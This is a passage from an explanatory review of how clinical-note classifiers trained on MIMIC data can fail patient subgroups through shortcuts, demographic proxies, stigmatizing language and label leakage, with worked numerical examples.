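# Subgroup failure in classifiers trained on hospital notes, and how to check for it before patients rely on them

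## Hospital notes, the MIMIC databases and the classifiers trained on them

A clinical-note classifier is a model that reads free text from a patient's record and outputs a label or a probability, such as the risk of dying in hospital. Researchers build these models to warn staff about patients who are getting worse, plan care after discharge, and find facts that nobody entered in a form. A model can be right about most patients and still fail badly for a subgroup, a set of patients who share an attribute such as sex, race, language or insurance. Average scores tend to hide this failure because the subgroup is often small. Someone has to look for it before the hospital uses the model, starting with the notes themselves.

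### What clinicians write, and for whom

Hospitals now collect much of the record through structured forms, but clinicians still write free text. Staff use it to communicate with one another, pass information to patients and document plans for care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*).

Nurses write nursing notes during their shifts. According to *FactEHR* (2024), which describes a dataset for checking facts in clinical notes, a nursing note assesses the patient at one point in time, one body system after another, and focuses less on future care. A physician's progress note, usually written daily, summarizes the previous day and sets out the plan for the next. The discharge summary is written at the end of the stay for the people who will look after the patient next. It covers the reason for admission, medical history, main findings, medications and next steps. It draws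 on all the earlier notes and may also contain information that appears nowhere else, as *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) points out.

Hospital notes record what clinicians noticed and had time to write down. Typos, abbreviations and bare numbers are common, and two clinicians can describe the same finding in quite different words. Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, cite an estimate that for each hour with patients, physicians spend one to two more hours writing notes and reviewing results. To save time, physicians copy in large blocks of data, and they may leave out what only an examination or a conversation would reveal, such as a wheeze.

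### The MIMIC databases

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a family of public databases of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds them with the hospital.

MIMIC-III covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 hospital admissions, plus 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age was 65.8, 55.9% were male, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. The database holds 2,083,180 notes in fifteen categories. Hsu and colleagues counted the five most common types of note after removing patients under 18 and invalid entries. Lengths are in tokens, the units software splits text into, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks.

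| Note type | Number of notes | Admissions with at least one | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 506,528 | 73.0% | 241 |
| Radiology report | 338,834 | 83.3% | 449 |
| Electrocardiogram report | 123,042 | 61.3% | 43 |
| Physician | 92,426 | 18.2% | 1,369 |
| Discharge summary | 47,572 | 96.7% | 2,195 |

Fewer than one admission in five has a physician note, so a classifier that depends on physician notes has no input for most patients. The category labels are also imprecise. According to *DENSE* (2025), MIMIC-III separates "Nursing", which holds structured progress notes, from "Nursing/other", which holds a mix of vital signs and interventions. Hsu and colleagues merged the two categories.

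The patients are mostly White and mostly on public insurance. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) examined a widely reused selection of 18,094 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 71.0% were White, 8.2% Black, 3.1% Hispanic and 2.4% Asian, with the rest under "other". Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, covered 57.1%, private insurance 31.0%, and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, 8.2%. Because researchers set aside only part of the data for testing, a test set can contain very few patients from the smaller groups. *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* (Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021) used 2,591 test cases for predicting death in hospital, of which 84 were Hispanic patients and 49 Asian.

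MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and includes emergency department patients as well as intensive care patients. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current release, which runs to 2022 and contains 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive care stays. The wider intake changes who is in the data. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an earlier release, women accounted for 52.2% of all hospital admissions but 44.2% of intensive care stays, and 2.1% of admissions ended in death, compared with 11.6% of intensive care stays.

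MIMIC-IV has fewer types of notes than MIMIC-III. It includes 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no nursing or physician notes. A researcher who wants to predict death from what nurses write on the first day still has to use MIMIC-III.

Before release, the MIT team removes the eighteen kinds of identifier listed in US health privacy law, including names, telephone numbers and addresses. It shifts each patient's dates by a random offset, which places the MIMIC-III stays between 2100 and 2200 but keeps the intervals between events. The team used dictionaries and pattern matching to find identifiers in the text of MIMIC-III. For MIMIC-IV, it used both a rule-based program and a neural network, and replaced anything either one flagged with three underscores. It also cut the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries because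 they carried a higher risk of identifying someone.

The tables that accompany the notes retain sex, race and insurance, so researchers can compare results between subgroups. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, but patient identifiers do not carry over from one to the other. A model trained on one database and tested on the other may therefore be tested on patients it was trained on. For studies that need both, the MIMIC team has published a subset of MIMIC-III patients who are not in MIMIC-IV.

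So much research uses data from this one hospital mainly because it shared its data when others did not. In the 1980s, Roger Mark of MIT needed heart recordings to develop monitoring software, but such collections were usually kept private. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* recounts how Mark's team annotated recordings from the Boston hospital and gave them away, and how other researchers then competed using them. MIMIC is likewise free to anyone who completes a course on research with human participants and signs a data use agreement. Other public intensive care databases exist, including one that covers 208 US hospitals, but most leave out free text, which is costly and difficult to de-identify.

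As a result, researchers reuse MIMIC heavily. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 36 studies of intensive care prediction models, 21 of which used a version of MIMIC. Medical language models depend on it even more. Nearly all of those reviewed in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* were trained on just MIMIC-III and PubMed, a library of biomedical papers. One hospital is a narrow base for a whole field, but sharing its data lets researchers check each other's results.

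### The usual tasks

Most studies use one of a few tasks, most commonly predicting death in hospital from records of the first 24 or 48 hours of a stay. Researchers exclude discharge summaries from this task because a summary written after a death would reveal the outcome. Readmission models can use discharge summaries, since they predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of going home. Diagnosis models assign conditions to a stay, such as the 25 acute and chronic conditions in the benchmark that Amir and colleagues used. Their labels usually come from billing codes, which trained coders choose after reading the signed notes.

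Models that extract social history find facts in the text instead of predicting future events. *Risk Factors Associated With Nonfatal Opioid Overdose* drew social and behavioral information from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, social work notes and rehabilitation notes across 48,869 admissions. MIMIC-IV contains much less of this information because its makers removed sections of the notes.

Some tasks may not need the notes. Hsu and colleagues gave their models 767 types of structured variable, such as laboratory results and vital signs. Adding the text improved predictions of readmission but made almost no difference to predictions of death. They also found that models trained on selected sentences, which made up 6.8% of all tokens, predicted readmission better than models trained on all the text. Much of a record seems to be irrelevant to any one task, and thousands of irrelevant words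 give a model many chances to learn misleading patterns.

### From a note to a prediction

A classifier that predicts death in hospital might take as input a nursing note like this invented one: "Pt lethargic, opens eyes to voice. BP 84/50, levophed started. No chest pain. Daughter at bedside, interpreter called." Levophed is a drug that raises blood pressure.

The simplest classifier counts words. A common scheme, tf-idf, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the note by the logarithm of (all notes ÷ notes containing that word), so a common word like "pt" counts for little and a rare one like "levophed" for a lot. Logistic regression then multiplies each word's value by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the constant is −2.0, which alone gives a risk of 12%. If "levophed" adds 0.9, "lethargic"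 0.5 and "interpreter" 0.3, the score is −0.3 and the risk 43%. Without the word "interpreter" it would be 35%. The method ignores word order, so "chest" and "pain" add the same amounts in "no chest pain" as in "chest pain", but anyone can print out the coefficients and see what the model relies on.

A fine-tuned transformer takes word order into account. BERT, a language model from Google, represents each token by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, and ClinicalBERT is a version with further training on clinical notes. Fine-tuning continues the training on patients whose outcome is known. BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, but Hsu and colleagues counted an average of 11,135 in all the notes from one admission.

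Amir and colleagues dealt with this by cutting up each patient's notes and keeping the ten most recent pieces of 512 tokens. The invented note would fit inside one of them. The model gives each piece its own probability, and a formula combines the *N* results:

P = (max + mean × N/c) / (1 + N/c), with c = 2.

The combined risk includes the highest score so that one alarming passage counts, and the average so that a single odd piece doesn't decide the result. If one piece out of ten scores 0.70 and the others 0.10, the average is 0.16 and the combined risk is (0.70 + 5 × 0.16)/6 = 0.25. With only two pieces, one at 0.70 and one at 0.10, the combined risk is 0.55. The same worrying passage therefore raises the combined risk more in a short record than in a long one, regardless of the patient's condition.

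A classifier can also handle a long record by splitting it into overlapping pieces and merging their numerical representations before making any prediction. Another option is a model with a longer input, such as Longformer, which takes 4,096 tokens. Alsaidi, Vincent and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* and found that BERT with overlapping pieces did best. Their task was to match a note to the right patient, so the ranking may not hold for predicting death.

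The third approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, without training it on the hospital's outcomes. The user gives the model the note and an instruction, such as to answer 1 if the patient will die in hospital and 0 otherwise, and a short program extracts the digit from the reply. Current models can process the notes of a typical admission at once and interpret drug names such as levophed. The digit doesn't give a probability, however. The user can ask for a percentage instead, but that figure is not calibrated to how often patients at this hospital die, and rewording the instruction may change it.

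All of these models can learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition, so it can fail for other patients or in other places. Notes differ between patient groups, so "interpreter" in the example above could become a shortcut if patients who needed an interpreter happened to die more often in the training data.

Prompted models are also especially suited to patient-facing use, in which a patient writes the input or receives the output without a clinician checking each case first. For example, a patient might type symptoms into a hospital's chat service from home. That text will look very different from the notes in MIMIC, which clinicians wrote for other clinicians.

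### Measuring performance on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 patients one of three risks of dying in hospital. Group A has 800 of the patients and group B has the other 200.

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients | Group A: died | Group B: patients | Group B: died | All: patients | All: died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 160 | 16 | 760 | 46 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 180 | 39 |
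| 60% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Total | 800 | 90 | 200 | 30 | 1,000 | 120 |

The hospital chooses a threshold, the predicted probability above which the model flags a patient. At a threshold of 50%, the model flags 60 patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 35 of the 120 who died, or 29%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 35 of 60, or 58%. Lowering the same model's threshold to 10% raises sensitivity to 62% (74 of 120) and cuts precision to 31% (74 of 240).

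Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 89% at the 50% threshold, but flagging nobody would score 88%. Accuracy can mislead for real models too. Röösli and colleagues tested a MIMIC-III model that predicts death from measurements such as heart rate, without notes. Its accuracy was 89.6%, but it flagged only 25.5% of the patients who died.

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, counting ties as half, so it does not depend on a threshold. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, AUROC is 0.73 overall, 0.76 in group A and 0.66 in group B. When the condition is rare, AUROC can stay high while most flags are false alarms, so Hsu and colleagues prefer the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision across all levels of sensitivity.

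Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The classifier is calibrated exactly in group A but not in group B, where 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% died. The combined figures barely show this because group A is so much larger. Over all 1,000 patients, 6% of those with a predicted risk of 5% died, and the death rates in the other two rows are also close to the predictions.

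Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the subgroup where it is least accurate. Group A scores 90% and group B 85%, so the worst-group accuracy is 85%. The model would also score 85% in group B if it flagged nobody there. Researchers often split the groups further by the true outcome. The worst subgroup is then the 30 patients in group B who died. The model flagged five of them, so its accuracy in that subgroup is 17%.

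## How documentation habits and traces of identity become shortcuts

A classifier is trained only on notes and outcomes, so it can't distinguish words that describe an illness, such as "lethargic," from words that describe a conversation, such as "interpreter."

### Why training favors a shortcut

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error over all training patients. Every patient counts equally, so a group that makes up a tenth of the patients contributes about a tenth of the average. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), this procedure favors an incidental attribute over the real signs when the attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. A stock phrase is much easier to learn than the signs of a spreading infection, which are scattered over several notes and worded differently by each nurse. Small datasets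 add to the problem because many different rules fit them equally well.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 10% of each group have a certain illness. Nurses on the wards that treat most of group A habitually write "will monitor closely" when they suspect it. Group B mostly goes to other wards, where few nurses use the phrase. It appears in 90% of the notes on ill patients in group A, 30% of the notes on ill patients in group B, and 5% of the notes on healthy patients in either group. A model that flags every note with the phrase, and uses nothing else, gets these results:

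| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ill, with the phrase | 810 | 30 | 840 |
| Healthy, with the phrase | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| Precision | 67% | 40% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 88.5% | 93.9% |

The model's overall accuracy is 93.9%, better than the 90% it would get by flagging nobody. In group B, though, it misses 70 of the 100 ill patients and is slightly less accurate than if it had flagged nobody.

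Now suppose the notes also contain a real sign of the illness, which appears for 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy patients in both groups. A model that used only this sign would find 80% of the ill patients in group B, instead of the 30% found by the model that uses the phrase. But its overall accuracy would be 93.5%, which is lower than the phrase model's, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the phrase model. The phrase model scores higher because it finds 90 more ill patients in group A and 50 fewer in group B.

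The phrase also makes the model's sensitivity depend on the mix of patients. If the hospital later took in equal numbers from the two groups and nothing else changed, sensitivity would fall from 84% to 60%.

### The parts of a prediction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula for what goes wrong. They treat each input *x* as a combination of core features, which indicate the label and keep their meaning everywhere, and attributes *a*, which do not belong to the label and whose frequency can vary from place to place. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label *y* into three factors:

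P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The core term is how often the core features occur with this label, divided by how often they occur overall. For a sign of illness, it is well above 1. The attribute term is the same ratio for the attributes, among patients whose core features are alike. If the attributes add no information about the label, this term equals 1 and has no effect. The class term P(y) is how common the label is.

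The model in the example ignores core features, so only the attribute and class terms remain. The phrase appears in 84% of notes on ill patients and 12.9% of all notes, so the attribute term is 0.84/0.129, or 6.5. Multiplying this by the class term of 0.10 gives a risk of 65%. For a note without the phrase, the attribute term is 0.16/0.871 and the risk is 1.8%. Within group B alone, the risk without the phrase would be 7.6%. The model therefore estimates about a quarter of the correct risk for a patient in group B whose nurse doesn't use the phrase.

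Yang and colleagues use the formula to define four basic ways training data can differ from the patients a model is later used on. They call these subpopulation shifts, and real datasets often contain several at once.

| Shift | What happens | Example in hospital notes | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label in training but not in later use | A phrase that marks illness only on some wards | Attribute |
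| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others in training | Few notes on patients who needed an interpreter | Attribute |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than the other in training | Few deaths among many survivors | Class |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute is missing from training but occurs in later use | The first patients from a newly opened clinic | Attribute, with no training data to estimate it |

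They also measure how severe each shift is. They measure spurious correlation with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. They measure the two kinds of imbalance with normalized entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common and falls toward 0 as one value approaches 100% of the data. In the example, both the groups and the labels are split nine to one, so both entropies are 0.47. For attribute generalization, they check whether the test data contain a subgroup that the training data lack.

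The formula shows how a shortcut distorts a prediction, but someone still has to decide which words in a note are core features and which are shortcuts, and that is often a matter of judgment. For example, "sickle", from sickle cell disease, is a clue to a patient's likely race and also part of the name of a dangerous illness. Yang and colleagues also assume that attributes are independent when they break the attribute term into one factor per attribute, but in a hospital, language, insurance and neighborhood are usually correlated.

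### Predicting race from notes that do not state it

A demographic proxy is wording or content that reveals a patient's group without naming it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how much proxy information nursing notes contain. They used 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They used only notes from each patient's first stay and included only patients who reported their race as White or Black, because other groups were small. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

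The researchers trained a model to predict race from the notes, then read its most predictive words to find terms that name race explicitly. They deleted every instance of "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so the researchers also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospitals that served as proxies for race from those notes.

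New models trained on the remaining text could still distinguish the groups. The best one, which combined logistic regression with a method based on decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUROC stayed above 0.7 among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, lung disease or obesity, and in every type of unit.

An earlier model by Boag and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.62 when predicting race from MIMIC notes, but it classified patients as either White or non-White. Adam and colleagues attribute the low score to that choice, since the "non-White" category combines groups whose notes may have little in common. The score is therefore weak evidence that race can't be predicted from notes.

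Some words predicted that a patient was Black because they refer to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as "sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension). Other words that predicted race reflect religion or origin, such as "baptist" and "bible" for Black patients at Columbia and "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian" for White patients.

The words about skin are harder to justify. "Reddened", "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale" and "rash" all pointed to White patients in Boston, yet nurses should look for redness and bruising in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that staff may be missing these signs on darker skin, but note that their analysis can't establish this. If they are right, "reddened" would be both a real sign of illness and a demographic proxy, and a model that treats it as an early sign of a pressure injury would have less information to use for Black patients.

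Descriptions of families and behavior also differed between Black and White patients. Among married women in MIMIC-III, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% and 22%, respectively. At Columbia, nurses used "demanding" for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. "Difficult" was more common for Black patients in Boston, but part of the difference came from "difficult stick", which describes veins that are hard to find with a needle. In several cases, a fine-tuned transformer changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a kind description of the family, such as "loving and caring".

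Deleting common skin-related words lowered the AUROC for predicting race in Boston from 0.83 to 0.76. With the 25 most predictive words for each race deleted, it was still 0.73. The remaining signal is spread over many words that each reveal little, which is one reason removing race terms is a weak remedy.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted MIMIC notes, five on White and five on Black patients, to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. Those who said they had "some idea" did worse, at 40%. A physician who reviews a model's predictions is therefore unlikely to notice that a passage conveys race.

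The experiment is weaker as a comparison of physicians with models. The researchers chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would not have done well on these ten notes either. The physicians also judged single notes, whereas the best model used everything that nurses wrote about a patient during the stay.

### From detectable race to unequal treatment

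The same study includes a simulation of what a model can do with this information. Adam and colleagues took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III with their real nursing notes. They randomly assigned half the patients an imaginary condition, such as acute pain, that called for treatment. Then they invented treatment decisions that favored White patients. At a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients received the treatment, compared with 70% of eligible Black patients.

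A logistic regression learned to predict the treatment from the condition and the words of the redacted notes, without being given the patient's race. Averaged over 100 runs, a bias of 10 points in the training decisions led to a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a bias of 30 points led to a gap of nearly 10. The model reproduced roughly a third of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly.

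The simulation shows that a model can learn unequal decisions from redacted notes. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in practice. Because the condition was random, only traces of race in the notes could help predict treatment, and the model had no clinical signs to learn instead. On the other hand, real notes might explain a biased decision more directly, for instance by calling a patient's pain exaggerated, and the model could then reproduce more of the bias than it did here.

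### Stigmatizing language

Adam and colleagues used models to find the differences between groups. Several other teams started with stigmatizing language and counted how often clinicians used it. This is wording that casts a patient in a negative light, such as "noncompliant", "combative" or "claims to be in pain".

*Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) searched admission notes from a Chicago medical center for 15 descriptors and used a trained model to discard irrelevant uses, such as a "non-compliant balloon". *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) looked for wording that casts doubt on a patient's honesty or reliability in notes from a five-hospital health system on the US East Coast. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) studied patients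 who gave birth at two hospitals in the Northeast. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for nine terms in the notes of New York's public hospital system.

Most of these studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have equal odds. The ratios below are adjusted for differences such as age and insurance.

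| Audit | Size | Main result by race |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 notes | Odds of a negative descriptor for Black patients 2.54 times those for White patients |
| Beach and colleagues | 13,065,081 notes | Odds of wording that undermines credibility, compared with White patients: Black 1.29, Hispanic 0.99, Asian 0.85 |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 18,646 patients | Odds of any stigmatizing language for Black patients 1.22 times those for White patients, or 1.16 after further adjustment for details of the birth |
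| Gogia and colleagues | 15,006,940 notes | Share of patients with at least one term, unadjusted: White 4.7%, Black 4.1%, Hispanic 2.1% |

Three of the audits found more of this language in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients, but the New York audit found slightly less. The methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Gogia and colleagues matched exact strings without checking the context, and they counted a different set of words in a system that serves many people with low incomes. In their data, health and housing mattered more than race. The terms appeared in notes on 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness, and the adjusted odds of their appearing were about ten times higher for patients with two or more chronic conditions.

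In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) studied notes from the same Chicago medical center as Sun and colleagues. They found that a diagnosis of opioid use disorder raised the chance of a negative descriptor 1.4 times as much as being Black did, and four times as much as chronic pain did. A word like "noncompliant" can therefore be a proxy for race, addiction, poverty or several of them together. A developer who finds that a model relies on the word can't tell from that alone which patients the model will fail.

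The audits also suggest that any single expression of this kind is a weak proxy for race. In the birth records, 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients had some stigmatizing language in their notes. Black patients made up 11.4% of all patients in the study and 12.7% of those with such language, so its presence barely changes the odds that a patient is Black. Wording that undermines a patient's credibility appeared in only 0.82% of the notes that Beach and colleagues examined. Hulchafo and colleagues found that positive language was also more common in notes on Black patients, which may mean that staff simply wrote more about them. The researchers also had to estimate race from names and addresses for the 45% of patients whose race the hospitals had not recorded.

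In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) compared 366 MIMIC-IV notes on gender-expansive patients (those who were transgender, nonbinary or otherwise outside the male–female binary) with 388 notes on other patients. They found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of the notes on gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others. Much of the gap came from misgendering, meaning pronouns or labels that contradict the patient's stated identity. Without misgendering, the figure for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%. They identified these patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample leaves out gender-expansive patients whose notes don't contain such words.

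The same word may also be used in a different tone for different patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used 5,043 MIMIC-IV sentences, each containing a potentially stigmatizing expression. Annotators judged the expression to be stigmatizing in context in 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients, 63.7% of those about White patients and 55.2% of those about Asian patients. The figures by sex were closer, at 66.6% for men and 62.1% for women. A transformer could learn such differences.

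Copying makes these expressions more prominent. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes, and most of the rest came from earlier documentation. One clinician's "refuses medication" can appear in a patient's record every day for a week. Marafino, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes*, limited the effect by taking the logarithm of each word's count, so the tenth copy of a phrase added much less than the first.

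Stigmatizing language can still carry medical information. "Noncompliant" may mean that a patient has stopped taking a drug that kept a heart condition under control. *Echoes of Biases* (2023) therefore hypothesizes that deleting such language would make a model worse at predicting death. The wording may also influence the outcome. In an experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, clinicians who read a made-up note with stigmatizing language planned less aggressive pain treatment. If notes affect care in this way, a model that learns from the wording is partly learning how staff treated patients after reading it.

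### Differences in style by language and sex

Notes can differ between groups even when they contain no judgmental words. The studies of birth admissions and the large East Coast system counted what clinicians wrote about patients, while *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) measured how they wrote it. It used 451 MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which annotators had marked every passage that records a medical decision, such as a diagnosis, a change of drug or advice for the patient.

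The passages about patients who did not speak English used simpler wording, with fewer proper nouns (a category that includes drug names), fewer syllables per word and a lower reading grade level. Notes on men contained more proper nouns and longer words, while notes on women had more pronouns and slightly more hedging words, such as "possible" or "likely". Differences between the larger ethnic groups were weak.

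Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the notes may be simpler because clinicians adapt their language to the patient or because they record less detail. If they record less detail, a classifier has less evidence about these patients. The comparison uses plain averages over passages, so the difference could also reflect a different mix of decisions. Advice to patients, for example, uses simpler and more conversational language than a list of drugs.

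Style did affect how well a model found the decision passages. Elgaar and Amiri trained a transformer that recovered 48% of them exactly. It recovered 58% of the passages with the smallest share of common function words, such as "if" and "you", but only 24% of those with the largest share. Much of the gap came from mismatches in where passages began and ended. When the researchers accepted partial overlaps, recovery rose to 71% and the gap shrank from 34 to 12 percentage points.

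The paper does not report the model's recovery of decisions separately for each patient group. The model may plausibly miss more decisions for women or for patients who speak little English, but nobody has shown this with these data.

A patient's language also leaves more direct traces in the notes. In the health system that Beach and colleagues studied, 41.2% of the notes on Hispanic patients were about someone who used an interpreter, as were 13.9% of those on Asian patients and 0.6% of those on White and Black patients. In a health system like that one, the word "interpreter" can reveal more about a patient's group than any of the stigmatizing expressions.

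### Notes that record a decision already taken

Some shortcuts come from decisions staff have already made. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model given everything in the record up to a patient's death could learn to predict death whenever staff turned off the ventilator in the past hour. Families and clinicians often stop treatment when they see no hope of recovery, so this rule would be accurate by almost any measure but useless in practice. This problem is called label leakage, which means that the input contains information about the outcome.

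The clearest case in notes is the abbreviation "CMO", for "comfort measures only". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) explains that a patient under such an order, who is usually terminally ill, receives only care meant to provide comfort while the illness takes its course. About 0.8% of patients in that study had such an order within 24 hours and 1.3% within 48 hours, while about 2% and 3.8% died. Because deaths are also rare, even a few notes recording these orders can account for a noticeable share of the deaths that a model appears to predict.

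The usual precaution is to use only data from the start of the stay. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which predicts death from coded events instead of free text, treats the first 48 hours of intensive care as the safe window and warns that scores on full stays are inflated. A time limit alone does not remove the problem, because some patients receive comfort care on the first day.

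Marafino and colleagues faced this problem with notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care. Their data covered 101,196 patients at three hospitals, including the one that supplied the MIMIC data. Of the patients who died, 14.7% died within those 24 hours, and their notes could contain "CMO" (comfort measures only) or "expired", which would reveal the outcome being predicted.

The researchers repeated the analysis with only the patients still alive after 24 hours. Adding notes improved the model's AUROC by about as much as in the original analysis, where it rose from 0.899 to 0.922, so early deaths evidently did not produce the improvement. But the check can't rule out all leakage. A patient whose family chose comfort care in the evening and who died two days later would still be in the data, with the decision written in the notes.

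Whether such a note counts as leakage depends on what the hospital wants from the model. A model for comparing death rates between hospitals may reasonably use everything known on the first day. If the model is meant to warn staff about patients who might still be saved, it makes no sense to count patients whom staff have already stopped trying to save. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* describes a model meant to select patients with dementia for earlier palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering. The most important topic for predicting death within two years consisted of words like "hospice", "palliative", "DNR" (do not resuscitate) and "CMO". To the extent that the model depends on those words, it selects patients with whom someone has already discussed palliative care.

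Less final decisions also leave traces. Ghassemi and colleagues mention that a doctor's early guess at a diagnosis can appear in the notes and later become the official label, in which case the model learns to repeat the guess. They also describe pneumonia patients with asthma, who died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A model trained on those records would learn that asthma protects against death from pneumonia. Doctors usually measure troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can treat even the order for the test as a sign of one.

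A model that relies on documentation habits can fail a subgroup if clinicians make or record decisions differently for different patients. Suppose staff wrote "comfort measures only" for 90% of dying patients in group A and 30% in group B, perhaps because they had fewer end-of-life conversations with families who needed an interpreter. A model that relied on this phrase to predict death would find 90% of the deaths in group A and 30% in group B.

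### Detecting race and using it

The evidence on race, language and gender does not prove that any particular clinical model relies on a patient's identity. Adam and colleagues trained their models to predict race, and they say that the ability to do so is not inherently harmful. But training a model to predict death pushes it to use traces of race only if they improve the prediction beyond what the signs of illness already allow.

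In the formula from Yang and colleagues, too, if an attribute is unrelated to the label among patients with the same core features, its term equals 1 and it has no influence on the correct prediction, however easy it is to detect. Their benchmark includes a set of MIMIC notes for predicting death, with 16,149 training examples. They list class imbalance as the only shift in this set and do not mark it for spurious correlation, so the attribute they examined was only weakly linked to death.

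A model can also fail one group when the link between group and outcome is weak. In the example of the 10,000 patients, exactly 10% of each group are ill, so the normalized mutual information between group and illness is 0. Between the phrase and illness, it is 0.46. The model that uses the phrase has learned nothing about group membership, but it still misses 70% of the ill patients in group B. A hospital has to compare the model's errors between groups to discover this failure. To find out that the phrase is responsible, it needs an edit test, which changes one detail of a note and records whether the prediction changes.

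## Choosing the groups, the outcome and the measure of error

A hospital that wants to compare a model's errors between groups must first choose which groups to compare, which entry in the record to treat as the true outcome, and which errors to count. The same model can pass or fail the check depending on these choices.

### Attributes and combinations

Clinicians write differently about patients depending on their race, sex, language and housing status, so a model's error rate could differ by any of these. Insurance is worth adding because it roughly indicates income, which hospitals rarely record. In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (2019), Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi compared errors by race, sex and insurance on two tasks. The error rate was highest for patients with public insurance when they predicted death from MIMIC-III intensive care notes,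 but highest for patients with private insurance when they predicted psychiatric readmission within 30 days. A list of at-risk groups based on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

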